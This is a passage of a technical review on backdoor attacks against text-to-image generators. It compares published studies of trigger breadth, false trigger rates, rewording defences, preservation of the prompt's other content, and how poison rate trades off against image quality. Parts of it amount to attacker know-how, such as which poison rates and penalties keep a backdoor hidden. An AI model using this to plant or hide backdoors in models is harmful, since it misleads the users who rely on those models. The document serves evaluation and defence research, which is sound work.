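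Even when a trigger looks like a password, the weights that carry the backdoor can respond strongly to many other tokens. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) measured how strongly the weights added by backdoored LoRA modules responded to each token in the model's vocabulary. The strongest responses came from the trigger, fragments of it, and tokens with similar embeddings. If the trigger is "fashion", for example, "fashionable" may also score high. For the trigger "pass=9071", more than 900 tokens scored high. Most of the fragments and similar tokens could also activate the backdoor, although the paper doesn't give a rate. Evaluators can use the scores to choose which tokens to test, since a high score doesn't guarantee activation.

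The backdoor can also replace words related to the one it was trained to replace. Zhai and colleagues found that their dog-to-cat model drew a kitten when the trigger came before "puppy", a word they had not used in training.

### Whether rewording breaks the trigger

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, tested breadth from the defender's side by altering each prompt before the model received it. Their alterations included substituting synonyms, translating parts of the prompt into other languages, making small spelling changes, and replacing look-alike characters with ordinary Latin letters. The table shows their results. They measured FID on 3,000 clean captions of face photographs.

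| Attack | Trigger | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Either of two look-alike characters | 100 | 0 | 41.36 | 31.25 |
| Textual inversion | "beautiful car" | 100 | 0 | 37.97 | 31.13 |
| | "[V]" | 100 | 0 | 41.85 | 31.07 |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99 | 28 | 28.92 | 22.73 |
| | "mignneko" | 100 | 30 | 38.67 | 26.12 |

Rickrolling fails as soon as a program restores the ordinary letter. A spelling mistake can be enough to stop the textual inversion backdoor, and the prompt "a photo of beautful car" produced a normal car. VillanDiffusion was more resistant, even though Chew and colleagues altered every word when testing "latte coffee" and added synonyms when testing "mignneko". They chose different settings for each attack, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack. They don't list translation among the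 settings for these results, so the table doesn't show whether it works.

The FID results suggest that the alterations improved the clean images, which is hard to believe. FID doesn't measure whether a misspelled prompt still produced what the user asked for. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later wrote that this defence greatly degrades clean images.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the 2024 method again in *PEPPER*, using an EvilEdit backdoor with the trigger "mb pen". The method left an ASR of 63% as judged by CLIP or 32% as judged by GPT-4o, and FID rose to 85, from about 12 without a defence. They suggest that spelling changes had altered the meaning of prompts, for example by turning "pen" into "pan" or "cat" into "car".

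Gentler rewording, by synonym replacement or paraphrasing, left the ASR at 99% to 100%. This may overstate how broadly the trigger fires, because "mb" is not an ordinary word and a synonym program could have left it in place. The trigger "beautiful cat" is a better example, because "pretty neko" (*neko* is Japanese for cat) still produced the target, a zebra.

The two papers also explain the effect of rewording differently. The 2024 paper found that textual inversion moved the trigger's embedding towards the target and away from its former neighbours, such as "beautiful automobile", so those neighbours were safe replacements. The 2025 paper argued that backdoors also affect the trigger's neighbours. Both could be right, because textual inversion learns a vector for one word, whereas EvilEdit changes weights that process every word.

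PEPPER, their newer defence, uses a language model to rewrite the prompt as a longer caption that describes the same picture in quite different words. It reduced the ASR for "mb pen" to 1% or less, with an FID of 38. But it failed on VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee", where the ASR was still 100% with short prompts and 73% to 81% with longer ones. One rewritten caption contains the phrase "creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage", which has no word in common with the trigger.

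If captions like that one activate the backdoor, its trigger has become something close to the idea of a milky coffee. Alternatively, this model may produce the target for many prompts that don't mention a drink. Testing it on such prompts would show which explanation is right, but the reported ASRs cover only prompts that began with the trigger.

### How longer prompts weaken a trigger

A trigger can also fail in a longer prompt. Chew and colleagues compared short prompts ("a photo of" plus the trigger) with 100 COCO captions that had the trigger added. With the captions, the ASR as judged by GPT-4o fell from 100% to 42% for textual inversion, and from 94% to 52% and 99% to 59% for Rickrolling's two characters. For EvilEdit, it fell from 100% to 5% with "beautiful cat" and to 1% with "mb pen". "Latte coffee" was again the exception, at 97%.

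They explain the drop through cross-attention, whose weights add up to one. If $M$ tokens receive equal shares, the trigger gets $1/M$, so going from 5 tokens to 15 would cut its share from 20% to about 7%. The "latte coffee" result shows that this can't be the whole explanation, since a strong enough backdoor evidently works with a small share.

Part of EvilEdit's drop may come from the test. One prompt describes photos of a person lying on a bed and then adds "beautiful cat". If the model leaves out the cat, even a working backdoor has nothing to turn into a zebra. Running the clean model on the same prompts would show how often it draws a cat.

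### The false trigger rate

Chen and colleagues measured the false trigger rate directly, using prompts that contain only part of the trigger's meaning. In their main example, the trigger is a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard and the target is an astronaut riding a horse on Mars.

Their theory shows why such a trigger is hard to confine. For two prompts $y$ and $y'$ whose text embeddings are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, they prove that the cross-attention outputs $A$ satisfy

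$$\lVert A(y)-A(y')\rVert \le \varepsilon\left(C_1\lVert W_v\rVert + C_2\lVert W_k\rVert\,\lVert W_v\rVert\right),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. They use this to explain why paraphrases of the trigger also work. But the proof uses only the distance between the embeddings, so it applies equally to a nearby prompt with a different meaning. To separate the two, the attacker needs larger weights, just as a GAN needs to be steeper to confine its target to a small region.

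Chen and colleagues tested how the weight of their penalty for responding to fragments of the trigger sentence affects both rates:

| Weight of the penalty | ASR, SD 1.5 (%) | False trigger rate, SD 1.5 (%) | ASR, SDXL (%) | False trigger rate, SDXL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 77.78 | 100 | 80.85 |
| Light | 100 | 27.93 | 100 | 29.79 |
| Chosen | 100 | 3.04 | 100 | 5.72 |
| Heaviest tested | 95.86 | 0.30 | 84.74 | 10.03 |

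Without the penalty, the ASR is perfect, but about four in five fragments activate the backdoor, which makes it nearly useless to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Raising the penalty weight to the chosen value lowers the false trigger rate without reducing the ASR. Beyond that value, reducing false triggers conflicts with keeping the ASR high on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while on SDXL the heaviest penalty makes both rates worse. Results at the weights in between are erratic, so small differences between single models don't mean much.

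The rates in this table are probably too low for realistic prompts. Chen and colleagues built the test from the same kind of fragments that the penalty covered in training. They also ran a harder test at the chosen weight, with 100 prompts of each type:

| What is wrong with the prompt | Example | SD 1.5 (%) | SDXL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subject | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 7.0 | 37.8 |
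| No action | "The cat near the backyard is with a tiny butterfly" | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| No object | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| No scene | "A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly" | 17.8 | 30.0 |
| Two elements missing | "A kitty is in the garden" | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Three elements missing | "A cat is sleeping on a sofa" | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Similar meaning | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2 | 8.0 |
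| Unrelated | "A red and white jet flying with some white clouds" | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On SDXL, the false trigger rate is 5.7% on fragments but 37.8% on prompts that leave out only the cat. A user who asks for a butterfly in a yard would get the astronaut more than a third of the time. A single average would hide this difference and depend on the mix of prompts. The average is 20.3% over the four prompt types with one missing element, but 11.4% over all eight types.

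Chen and colleagues conclude that prompts less similar to the trigger generally have lower false trigger rates. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, prompts without a subject are less similar to the trigger than prompts without an object (average CLIP similarity of 0.66 versus 0.72), but they activate the backdoor more than twice as often. An evaluator therefore can't use a similarity threshold instead of measuring the false trigger rate.

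### Activation outside the intended class

In some generators that take a class label instead of a prompt, a false activation can mean that the target appears in the wrong class. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) studied an attack on such generators that needs no action from the attacker after release. When a user requests the victim class, some of the images show a different class with a small magenta square. The user might then train a classifier on these images without noticing.

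One experiment used GTSRB, a 43-class dataset of German traffic signs. With one victim class and one target class, the square appeared in 22.3% of images for the victim class. Aiken and colleagues report that it also appeared in 0.6% of images for other classes, but their results table gives 0.3% for the same setting. They describe the change in FID as negligible, and the score was 1.03 points better than the clean model's. This is unsurprising because rare failures barely affect FID.

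At a rate of 0.6%, 10,000 images would include 60 unintended targets. Aiken and colleagues generated 1,000 images per class to train their classifiers. At 0.6%, the 42 other classes would contain about 252 images with the square, more than the 223 or so in the victim class. Even at 0.3%, they would contain about 126, so anyone who looked through them would have a fair chance of finding one.

The rate also depends on the noise and the sampler. The model learned to respond to a pattern in the noise only for the victim class, so the pattern with any other class is only part of the trigger. With the standard sampler, the pattern and a wrong class produced the square in at most 0.5% of images. With the faster DDIM sampler, the rate for traffic signs reached 6.2% in the same setting and 11.7% in a version of the attack with every class as a target.

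With ordinary noise and DDIM sampling, the backdoor fired 0.0% of the time outside the victim class in every setting, but this may reflect a small sample. Aiken and colleagues tested traffic signs with DDIM and four other fast samplers, and every nonzero rate they report outside the victim class matches a whole number of images out of 256. If the zeros also come from 256 images, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

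The choice of classes to test also matters. In earlier runs on traffic signs, unrelated classes never showed the square, but requests for the target class sometimes did, so a test on random classes could easily have missed the problem. Aiken and colleagues attribute the unwanted squares to overfitting, made worse by the uneven class sizes. When the square had only one possible position, adding copies of the target class's training images brought their rate back to zero.

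### The minimum test

An evaluation of a trigger needs at least three rates:

- **The rate on the full trigger** is the ASR. The prompts should be as long and varied as those that users write, since EvilEdit's 100% on short prompts fell to 5% or less on longer ones.
- **The rate on near-triggers** is the false trigger rate. The prompts should include parts of the trigger, the same words in another order or position, synonyms, and similar meanings. Each type needs its own figure, and none of the prompts should come from the backdoor's training data.
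- **The rate on unrelated prompts** shows whether the target leaks into ordinary use. It needs the largest sample, because even a low rate matters when most prompts are of this type.

Each rate also needs a baseline from the clean model. *BlackMirror* shows why with a backdoor whose trigger is "kitty" and whose target is a cat. The backdoored model draws a cat for "kitty placed on the mantel", as any working model would.

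A sample of 100 images is too small to measure how often the backdoor fires by accident on unrelated prompts. If the true rate is 0.6%, 100 independent images have a 55% chance of containing no unintended target. With 500 images, that chance falls to about 5%.

Neither of the last two rates can replace the other. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 user prompts are near-triggers, and that 30% of them activate the backdoor, compared with 0.1% of the remaining 9,980. The near-triggers would cause about 6 accidental activations and the unrelated prompts about 10.

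## Producing the target without losing the rest of the image

A triggered image counts towards the attack success rate (ASR) if it shows the target, even if it omits everything else in the prompt. When the target is a cat, a user who asked for a dog in an umbrella might dismiss a cat in an umbrella as an ordinary mistake by the model, but probably not a cat on a bare floor. A program can also detect such mismatches by comparing prompts with images, and *BlackMirror* bases its detector on them.

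Preserving the rest of the image matters more when someone other than the attacker types the prompt. An attacker who uses the trigger to get a forbidden picture past a text filter may not care about the rest of the scene, but one who wants other people to activate the backdoor and accept the result needs to preserve most of it.

### Scoring what is left of the prompt

According to Lin and colleagues, earlier evaluation methods ignored the part of the prompt that the backdoor isn't meant to change. Their benchmark therefore adds a preservation success rate (PSR), which GPT-4o computes from the same triggered image as the ASR. PSR is scored like the question-and-answer accuracy for clean prompts, but without questions about whatever the backdoor is supposed to alter. If the prompt is "A young man holding a cat on the street" and the backdoor is meant to replace the cat, the remaining items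 are man, young man and street. An image of an old man on a street would score two thirds.

The type of target determines which items remain. The prompt "Three black dogs running on the beach" produces four questions when the target is a patch, because the patch shouldn't change anything else. It produces three when the target is a style, because GPT-4o leaves out style descriptions, including the colour black. When the target replaces the dogs, only the beach is left to ask about. Lin and colleagues therefore warn that PSR, like most of their scores, is comparable only within one type of target.

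The rule is lenient for object replacement, since an image of one white cat on a beach scores 100% even if the user asked for three black animals. An incoherent scene can also score well. *REDEditing* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested EvilEdit with "cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target. Given the prompt "A man feeds a cat", the backdoored model swapped the animal, but parts of the scene no longer made sense. GPT-4o could still answer "yes" when asked whether the image contains a man.

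Guo and colleagues' attack also changes attributes that go with the object, such as what an animal eats. This should make the image more natural, but it can also remove details the user asked for. If the user asks for a cat eating fish and gets a zebra eating grass, the picture is coherent but the fish is gone. The extra change makes the picture more convincing to somebody who sees only the picture, but it gives the person who wrote the prompt one more discrepancy to notice. Guo and colleagues illustrate the gain in naturalness with sample images but don't score it.

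PSR also needs a baseline, because even a clean model leaves out some of what a prompt describes. The benchmark doesn't report PSR for the clean model. The milder attacks scored 83% to 84% on clean prompts, so a PSR in the low to mid 80s is probably close to the best that Stable Diffusion 1.5 can do.

### Success and preservation in five attacks

The next table shows GPT-4o's scores for the five dog-to-cat attacks. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the possible range for preservation among successful images alone.

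| Attack | ASR (%) | PSR, all triggered images (%) | PSR, successful images only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8 | 5.5 | 2–6 |
| Textual inversion | 88.7 | 30.3 | 21–34 |
| EvilEdit | 61.1 | 85.3 | 76–100 |
| DreamBooth | 51.3 | 60.2 | 22–100 |
| BadT2I | 40.3 | 82.2 | 56–100 |

The last column is necessary because PSR is an average over all triggered images, including those in which the backdoor failed. A failed attack usually leaves the scene intact, so failures raise the score. If $a$ is the ASR, $P$ the overall preservation rate, and $q_{\text{hit}}$ and $q_{\text{miss}}$ the rates in successful and failed images, then

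$$P = a\,q_{\text{hit}} + (1-a)\,q_{\text{miss}} .$$

Since $q_{\text{miss}}$ must be between 0 and 1, $q_{\text{hit}}$ must be between $(P-1+a)/a$ and $P/a$, and it can't exceed 1. For Rickrolling and textual inversion, this range is narrow and low, so these attacks lose most of the scene when they work. EvilEdit keeps most of it. For DreamBooth and BadT2I, the published averages are consistent with either result.

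One attack Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. This allows attacks to be compared on two goals without deciding how much each goal matters. EvilEdit dominates both DreamBooth and BadT2I because it has a higher ASR and a higher PSR than either. An attacker who cared only about these two measures would have no reason to choose DreamBooth or BadT2I.

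No attack in the table dominates Rickrolling, textual inversion or EvilEdit. EvilEdit scores 36 points lower than Rickrolling on success but 80 points higher on preservation, so which is better depends on the attacker's purpose. If the image classifier (ViT) rather than GPT-4o measures success, DreamBooth has a higher success rate than EvilEdit, and no attack dominates DreamBooth either.

An attack can be undominated even if it rarely works. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, BadT2I had an ASR of 8.3%, but its PSR of 92.0% was the highest of the five, so no other attack could dominate it. Almost all of that PSR comes from images in which the backdoor had no effect, so preservation in the successful images could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. A model with no backdoor would probably be undominated for the same reason, so these comparisons should exclude attacks below some minimum ASR.

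### Why these results don't establish a law

The table doesn't show that attackers have to trade success for preservation. Among undominated attacks, a higher ASR always comes with a lower PSR, because an attack that was better than another on both measures would dominate it. It is also unsurprising that three of the five attacks are undominated. If the two scores were unrelated, at least three of five would be undominated 38% of the time.

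Across all five attacks, the rank correlation between ASR and PSR is −0.7. It weakens to −0.4 without Rickrolling, whose low preservation is deliberate. With so few attacks, either figure could easily be due to chance.

The benchmark also ran each attack at only one setting, so its table shows one point on each attack's curve of possible results. Training BadT2I for longer, or giving its backdoor loss more weight, would produce a different pair of scores. The triggers differ too, from an invisible space to the phrase "beautiful dog", so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

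A different choice of objects could change how the methods compare. In the test by Guo and colleagues, with a cat as the trigger and a zebra as the target, EvilEdit had an ASR of 82.0%, slightly ahead of Rickrolling at 80.4%. A ViT classifier judged success both in that test and in the benchmark, where EvilEdit's ASR was only 37.1%. The classifier may recognize a zebra more easily than a cat, but the prompts also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

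One of the benchmark's defences, which replaces words in the prompt with synonyms, comes closest to a test within a single attack. It reduced textual inversion's ASR from 88.7% to 40.0% and raised its PSR from 30.3% to 67.5%. EvilEdit's scores changed in the same directions, but by less. Oddly for a defence, it raised BadT2I's ASR from 40.3% to 83.3%, while lowering its PSR from 82.2% to 66.7%. In all three cases, a higher ASR came with a lower PSR. This fits the idea that these backdoors damage the scene when they activate, although the rewording also changes what the model is asked to draw.

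A proper test would vary the strength of each attack, repeat the training several times and use many pairs of objects. If preservation always fell as success rose, whatever the method, that would be good evidence of a general conflict.

### Whether the altered component explains the pattern

The attacks change different parts of the generator, which could explain some of the differences. EvilEdit edits how the cross-attention layers translate the trigger phrase, so words such as "beach" should still contribute much as before. Lin and colleagues examined attention maps, which show where each word affects the picture. The maps for different words remained distinct with EvilEdit but became alike with a version of VillanDiffusion that replaces the whole image. Lin and colleagues suggest that a precise target, such as a swapped object, has little influence on the other descriptions.

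Textual inversion also passes the rest of the prompt to the denoiser, but the new word's vector may encode more than a cat, including the composition of the few pictures it was learned from. It may also draw attention away from the other words. Either effect would explain the low preservation, but the benchmark doesn't test for them.

Some of DreamBooth's loss has little to do with the trigger. Its accuracy was only 70.9% even on clean prompts, and its PSR of 60.2% is not much lower. Textual inversion had a clean accuracy of 84.3% and a PSR of 30.3%. The two scores are based on somewhat different questions, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of 54 points.

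Lin and colleagues conclude from comparing these two methods that modifying fewer weights is better for an attacker. This conjecture fits the success rates and the clean images but not the preservation results, since DreamBooth's PSR is twice textual inversion's.

Rickrolling is the clearest case in which the modified component doesn't explain how much of the image is preserved. Its object and style versions both change only the text encoder. The benchmark's object version replaces the whole prompt, so the denoiser has no information about the rest of the scene, and a PSR of 5.5% is consistent with the attack's design. The style version keeps the user's prompt and has a PSR of 65.9%.

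*Tuning Just Enough*, a 2026 study of text-encoder attacks, uses the Rickrolling method to replace only the word "dog" in the user's prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this attack had an ASR of 99%. The study doesn't score preservation, but the attacker had at least trained the encoder to keep the rest of the prompt. What the attacker trains the model to produce can therefore matter more than which part they train. BadT2I supports this too. It retrains the denoiser, as DreamBooth does, but its loss rewards matching what the clean model would draw for the same scene with a cat, and its PSR is 22 points higher than DreamBooth's.

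### Patches, styles and replaced objects

A patch or a style can be added to almost any picture without contradicting the prompt. A cat can't replace a dog without contradicting it. The benchmark's results for these types of target are as follows:

| Target | Attack | ASR (%) | PSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in one corner | BadT2I | 99.6 | 89.7 |
| | BiBadDiff | 34.1 | 25.7 |
| Black-and-white photo | BadT2I | 91.3 | 90.7 |
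| | Rickrolling | 96.3 | 65.9 |
| Dog to cat | BadT2I | 40.3 | 82.2 |

BadT2I's patch and style backdoors score about 90% or more on both measures, and its object backdoor differs mainly in success. Lin and colleagues suggest that the method suits targets that don't conflict with the original content, and that such targets may be easier in general. They also conjecture that Rickrolling preserves the original content less well in the style attack because its look-alike character alters the words it appears in and so disturbs the prompt.

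BiBadDiff shows that a compatible target isn't enough. The attack mislabels training images but doesn't change the training procedure. On clean prompts, the resulting model scored only 19.5% on GPT-4o's questions, so it had lost most of its ability to follow prompts, with or without a trigger.

The parts of the picture that the trigger influences fit the idea of conflict. Zhai and colleagues mapped this influence as models with each type of BadT2I backdoor drew a dog running across a field. For the patch backdoor, the influence was concentrated in the corner with the patch, which covers a sixteenth of a standard 512-by-512 image. For the style backdoor, it spread over the whole picture. For the dog-to-cat backdoor, it was on the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. The trigger and the word "dog" therefore have conflicting effects on the same part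 of the picture.

*When LoRA Betrays* describes a similar conflict. Ordinary LoRA training on poisoned data, meant to make "cool car" produce a different object, resulted in an extremely low ASR. The paper attributes this to "semantic conflict", presumably because the model was also learning to draw cars for "car". The paper's own attack, designed to deal with this problem, succeeded, so conflict makes object replacement harder but doesn't rule it out.

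The evidence that styles are easy targets is weaker than the table suggests. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, ASR ranged from 88.5% to 98.8% for the three patches, from 65.8% to 73.0% for the two object swaps, and from 60.1% to 75.7% for the three styles. The best style did better than the best object swap, but on average the styles did slightly worse, at 66.9% compared with 69.4%.

Since each type had its own classifier, a difference of a few points between types means little. But styles don't have the 51-point advantage here that they had in the benchmark. Patches scored highest in both. They also took only 2,000 training steps, compared with 8,000 for objects and styles, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn pixel patterns faster than meanings. Planting one backdoor of each type in the same model gave similar results, with ASRs of 98.1% for the patch, 61.8% for the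 object and 72.9% for the style.

Styles also score high on preservation partly because of how preservation is defined. A black-and-white photo of a red umbrella has lost the red, but GPT-4o is instructed to ignore descriptions like "red" when scoring styles. A user who had asked for a red umbrella would probably notice. Counting colour words as content to preserve would make the test of the black-and-white style fairer.

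On some older measures, a backdoor scores better when it loses more of the original content. Zhai and colleagues computed the CLIP similarity between triggered images and the user's original prompt, and took a lower value to mean a stronger backdoor. A backdoor that erased the entire scene would therefore score well. They also computed the similarity to the target prompt, which names the new object and keeps the rest of the scene, so this score depends on both whether the new object appears and whether the rest of the scene remains. In the benchmark, BadT2I has the second-highest target similarity of the five dog-to-cat attacks despite having the lowest ASR.

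The most direct test of the conflict explanation would keep the method and objects the same and vary only whether the new object replaces the old one or appears alongside it. Lin and colleagues did part of this by adapting BadT2I's method to add a zebra next to a dog, but they show only sample pictures, without scores. If adding the zebra worked much more often than replacing the dog with one, the conflict would be the likely cause.

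### Replacing one word or the whole prompt in Stable Diffusion 3

*Tuning Just Enough* compares four types of target on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model with three text encoders. The backdoor could replace the whole prompt, an object, the style or an action, for example by turning "pointing" into "holding". When the attacker altered all three encoders, the results were:

| What the backdoor replaces or adds | ASR (%) | FID on clean prompts |
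|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean model) | 0 | 24.46 |
| Whole prompt | 97.8 | 25.99 |
| Object | 100 | 25.08 |
| Style | 100 | 25.00 |
| Action | 76 | 25.10 |

Replacing the whole prompt raised FID by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the local changes. The study's explanation is that changing the entire content is a more complex task. The gap of about 0.9 is several times the random variation expected with 10,000 images, judging from the earlier experiments on GANs. Each figure also averages over three to five targets.

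The study repeated the measurement for all seven combinations of altered encoders. Replacing the whole prompt gave the highest FID in six of them. These six results are not independent, because the attacker trains each encoder once and reuses it in several combinations.

The extra damage seems avoidable. When the study trained small LoRA modules on the same three encoders, the backdoor that replaced the whole prompt had an ASR of 99% and an FID of only 25.01. The ordering also doesn't clearly hold on other models. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the Rickrolling method and a single target of each type, FID was 19.83 for the whole prompt and 20.13 for an object, compared with 19.7 for the clean model. On SDXL, all the backdoored models scored slightly better than the clean one.

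These figures concern clean images, so they don't show how much of the scene survives after a trigger. The success rates suggest, though, that unaltered encoders may help keep the scene in place. Altering the two smaller encoders replaced the whole prompt in 70% of cases, and altering the third as well raised this to 98%. When the target was an object, altering one encoder was enough in 100% of cases. An unaltered encoder still passes the user's original prompt to the denoiser, which would make the scene harder to erase. An attacker who alters fewer encoders might therefore preserve more of the scene, but confirming this would require a preservation score.

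Conflict with the prompt also doesn't fully explain the difference between objects and actions. Both targets contradict the prompt, but objects reached 100% and actions only 76%. Stable Diffusion 3 may be poor at drawing the requested interactions, or the model that answered questions about the images may have misjudged them. Asking the clean model directly for a boy holding a dog, and scoring the results with the same question-answering model, would show how much of the 24% shortfall is unrelated to the backdoor.

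### Evidence from other recent generators

*Awakening the Hydra* tested its object-replacement attack on three generations of Stable Diffusion. Human judges found the target in 98.8% of triggered images on version 1.5, 96.6% on SDXL and 94.7% on version 3.5. Accuracy on clean prompts was 96% or higher on all three. The paper also shows triggered images that keep most of the scene described in long prompts with attributes, actions and settings. It doesn't report how often this happens, so readers can't tell how typical those images are.

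Guo and colleagues report an attack success rate of 84.6% on SDXL, compared with about 91% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. They don't report a preservation rate for any of these models.

Backdoors also work in generators that don't use diffusion. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) attacked Liquid and Janus-Pro, two models that produce images as a sequence of tokens, as language models do with text. The targets were additions to the scene, such as a brand logo, a rainbow flag or somebody smoking. They inserted triggers into 1,000 prompts written by real users, and a Gemini model detected the target in 25.6% to 86.0% of the images, depending on the model, trigger and target. FID on clean prompts stayed close to that of models without a backdoor.

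These results suggest that a target can be compatible with the prompt and still be hard to produce. When the attacker only poisoned the training data, the ASR was 34% to 41% for a pear-shaped logo and 62% to 86% for the rainbow flag, even though a logo on a poster contradicts the prompt no more than a flag does. The logo may be harder to draw recognizably, and many scenes may have no natural place for it. A patch avoids both problems because it always goes in the same corner of the image.

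Braun and colleagues solve a similar scoring problem, although they don't measure how much of the prompt survives. In one version of their attack, the model also writes text promoting the target, and they count how often the image and text both succeed. For the rainbow flag on Liquid, the image succeeded in 58.8% of cases, the text in 79.2% and both in 48.4%. In another version of that backdoor, which required access to the model, the image rate was almost the same at 58.2%, but the joint rate was higher at 57.8%.

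ASR and PSR, reported separately, don't determine how often the same image contains the target and preserves the rest of the prompt. Since GPT-4o already scores both on each image, the benchmark could report the share of triggered images that contain the target and keep, say, four fifths of the remaining items.

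## How the amount of poisoning shifts the balance

An attacker who controls training can shift the balance between a reliable backdoor and good clean images mainly by changing the poison rate (the share of training examples that carry the backdoor) or the weight that the loss gives to the target. Several papers have varied one of these and measured both target error and FID on clean inputs. Most use a single fixed picture as the target, so the target error is a mean squared error.

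### BadDiffusion's loss

BadDiffusion has one loss for clean training examples and another for poisoned ones. In outline, the loss that Chou and colleagues use is

$$L = \begin{cases} \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2 & \text{if the example is clean} \\ \lVert \epsilon + k_t\, r - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t, t) \rVert^2 & \text{if it is poisoned} \end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's estimate. The first case is ordinary DDPM training. In the second case, the denoiser receives a noisy mixture $x'_t$ of the target and $r$, a training photograph with the trigger pasted over part of it. The mixture contains more of $r$ and less of the target as $t$ grows. The denoiser has to estimate the noise plus a multiple $k_t$ of $r$, so removing its estimates step by step leads from a triggered start to the target.

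If the poison rate is $p$, the average loss is $(1-p)$ times the clean loss plus $p$ times the poisoned loss. The poison rate acts much like the weight $\lambda$ in the GAN attacks, with $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. A rate of 5% corresponds to a weight of about 0.05, 50% to 1 and 90% to 9. Unlike a higher $\lambda$, a higher poison rate also replaces clean examples. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 photographs, so at a rate of 90% only 5,000 stay clean.

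### The poison-rate sweep on CIFAR-10

Chou and colleagues took a model that Google had trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. They tested seven poison rates, two triggers (a grey box and a stop sign) and five targets. The table shows three of the ten trigger-target combinations and includes a simple target they call Corner. Each figure is an average over three runs.

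| Poison rate | Grey box, hat: error | FID | Grey box, Corner: error | FID | Stop sign, hat: error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 0.241 | 14.83 | 0.106 | 14.83 | 0.241 | 14.83 |
| 5% | 0.158 | 8.53 | 0.053 | 9.92 | 0.080 | 8.32 |
| 10% | 0.0070 | 8.81 | 0.0026 | 10.98 | 0.0043 | 7.57 |
| 20% | <0.0001 | 8.89 | 0.0001 | 12.86 | 0.0005 | 8.17 |
| 30% | <0.0001 | 9.14 | <0.0001 | 14.78 | <0.0001 | 7.77 |
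| 50% | <0.0001 | 10.25 | <0.0001 | 20.10 | <0.0001 | 7.77 |
| 70% | <0.0001 | 11.97 | <0.0001 | 28.52 | <0.0001 | 7.83 |
| 90% | <0.0001 | 19.09 | <0.0001 | 55.42 | <0.0001 | 7.77 |

The target error drops sharply between poison rates of 5% and 10% and is negligible by 30%. In all ten combinations, FID is below the original model's 14.83 at every poison rate up to 30%. On these figures, an attacker can choose a rate of 10% or 20% without reducing the quality of clean images.

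The errors Chou and colleagues report cast doubt on their conclusion that a 5% poisoning rate is enough in most settings. The study of merged models counted an image as a success if its error was below 0.05. At 5% poisoning, Chou and colleagues' average error is above that threshold in all ten combinations, while at 10% it is below 0.01 in all ten.

Some runs can succeed even when the average result is poor, though. Suppose that each triggered run at 5% produced either the exact hat or an image as far from it as the original model's. An average error of 0.158 would then mean that the grey box worked about 34% of the time. SSIM gives a similar estimate, since it averaged 0.31 and was close to 0 for the original model's output. For the stop sign, the error calculation gives 67%, and the average SSIM was 0.65. The close agreement between the two measures suggests that these backdoors worked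 completely in some runs and failed in others.

The improvement in FID is harder to interpret because the original model didn't receive the 50 extra epochs of training. Chou and colleagues controlled for this by fine-tuning the original on clean photographs for 50 epochs. They describe the resulting FID of about 28.59 as better than the original's, but it is higher, and lower is better. If the figure is a misprint for something like 8.59, the extra training explains the improvement, and the Corner backdoor did some damage even at 5% poisoning. If 28.59 is correct, clean training nearly doubled the FID while poisoned training almost halved it, which would be very odd.

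Above 30% poisoning, the result depends on the trigger and the target. At 90%, the FID was between 7.2 and 8.0 for every target with the stop sign trigger, but between 12.3 and 55.4 with the grey box. The number of clean photographs was the same for both triggers, so a shortage of clean data can't fully explain the difference. Chou and colleagues suggest that a simple trigger makes training more likely to collapse and that a colourful or complex target protects against overfitting. The grey-box results fit the suggestion about targets, since the shoe and the hat did much less damage than the three simpler targets.

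FID doesn't show what went wrong in the worst cases. The model might generate slightly worse images for all clean inputs, or it might generate the target for some of them. Counting how many outputs from clean inputs match the target would distinguish the two. Generating the target for clean inputs would be far more likely to expose the attacker.

### Poison rate and length of training

Chou and colleagues also measured the grey-box backdoor every 10 epochs. Multiplying the poison rate by the number of epochs and the 50,000 training images gives the number of poisoned examples that the model had seen, counting repeats. The results for the hat are:

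| Poison rate | Epochs | Poisoned examples seen | Target error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 50,000 | 0.164 | 14.94 |
| 5% | 40 | 100,000 | 0.073 | 10.99 |
| 20% | 10 | 100,000 | 0.084 | 18.10 |
| 20% | 20 | 200,000 | 0.0071 | 16.11 |
| 20% | 50 | 500,000 | <0.0001 | 9.14 |
| 50% | 20 | 500,000 | <0.0001 | 21.74 |

For this target, the number of poisoned examples seen predicts the error much better than the poison rate. After 100,000 poisoned examples, the error was about the same at a 5% poison rate as at 20%. The errors differed more for Corner, where after 500,000 poisoned examples they were 0.0002 at 20% and 0.007 at 50%.

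In each matched pair, the model with the lower poison rate has a much better FID. It had also trained for longer and seen many more clean photographs. An attacker with enough computing time could therefore choose a low rate and improve on both measures.

Training from scratch supports this. At a poisoning rate of 5% and 400 epochs, the error was below 0.0001 for both the hat and Corner. The FID was about 18, worse than after fine-tuning, but we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the backdoor without a clean model trained from scratch in the same way.

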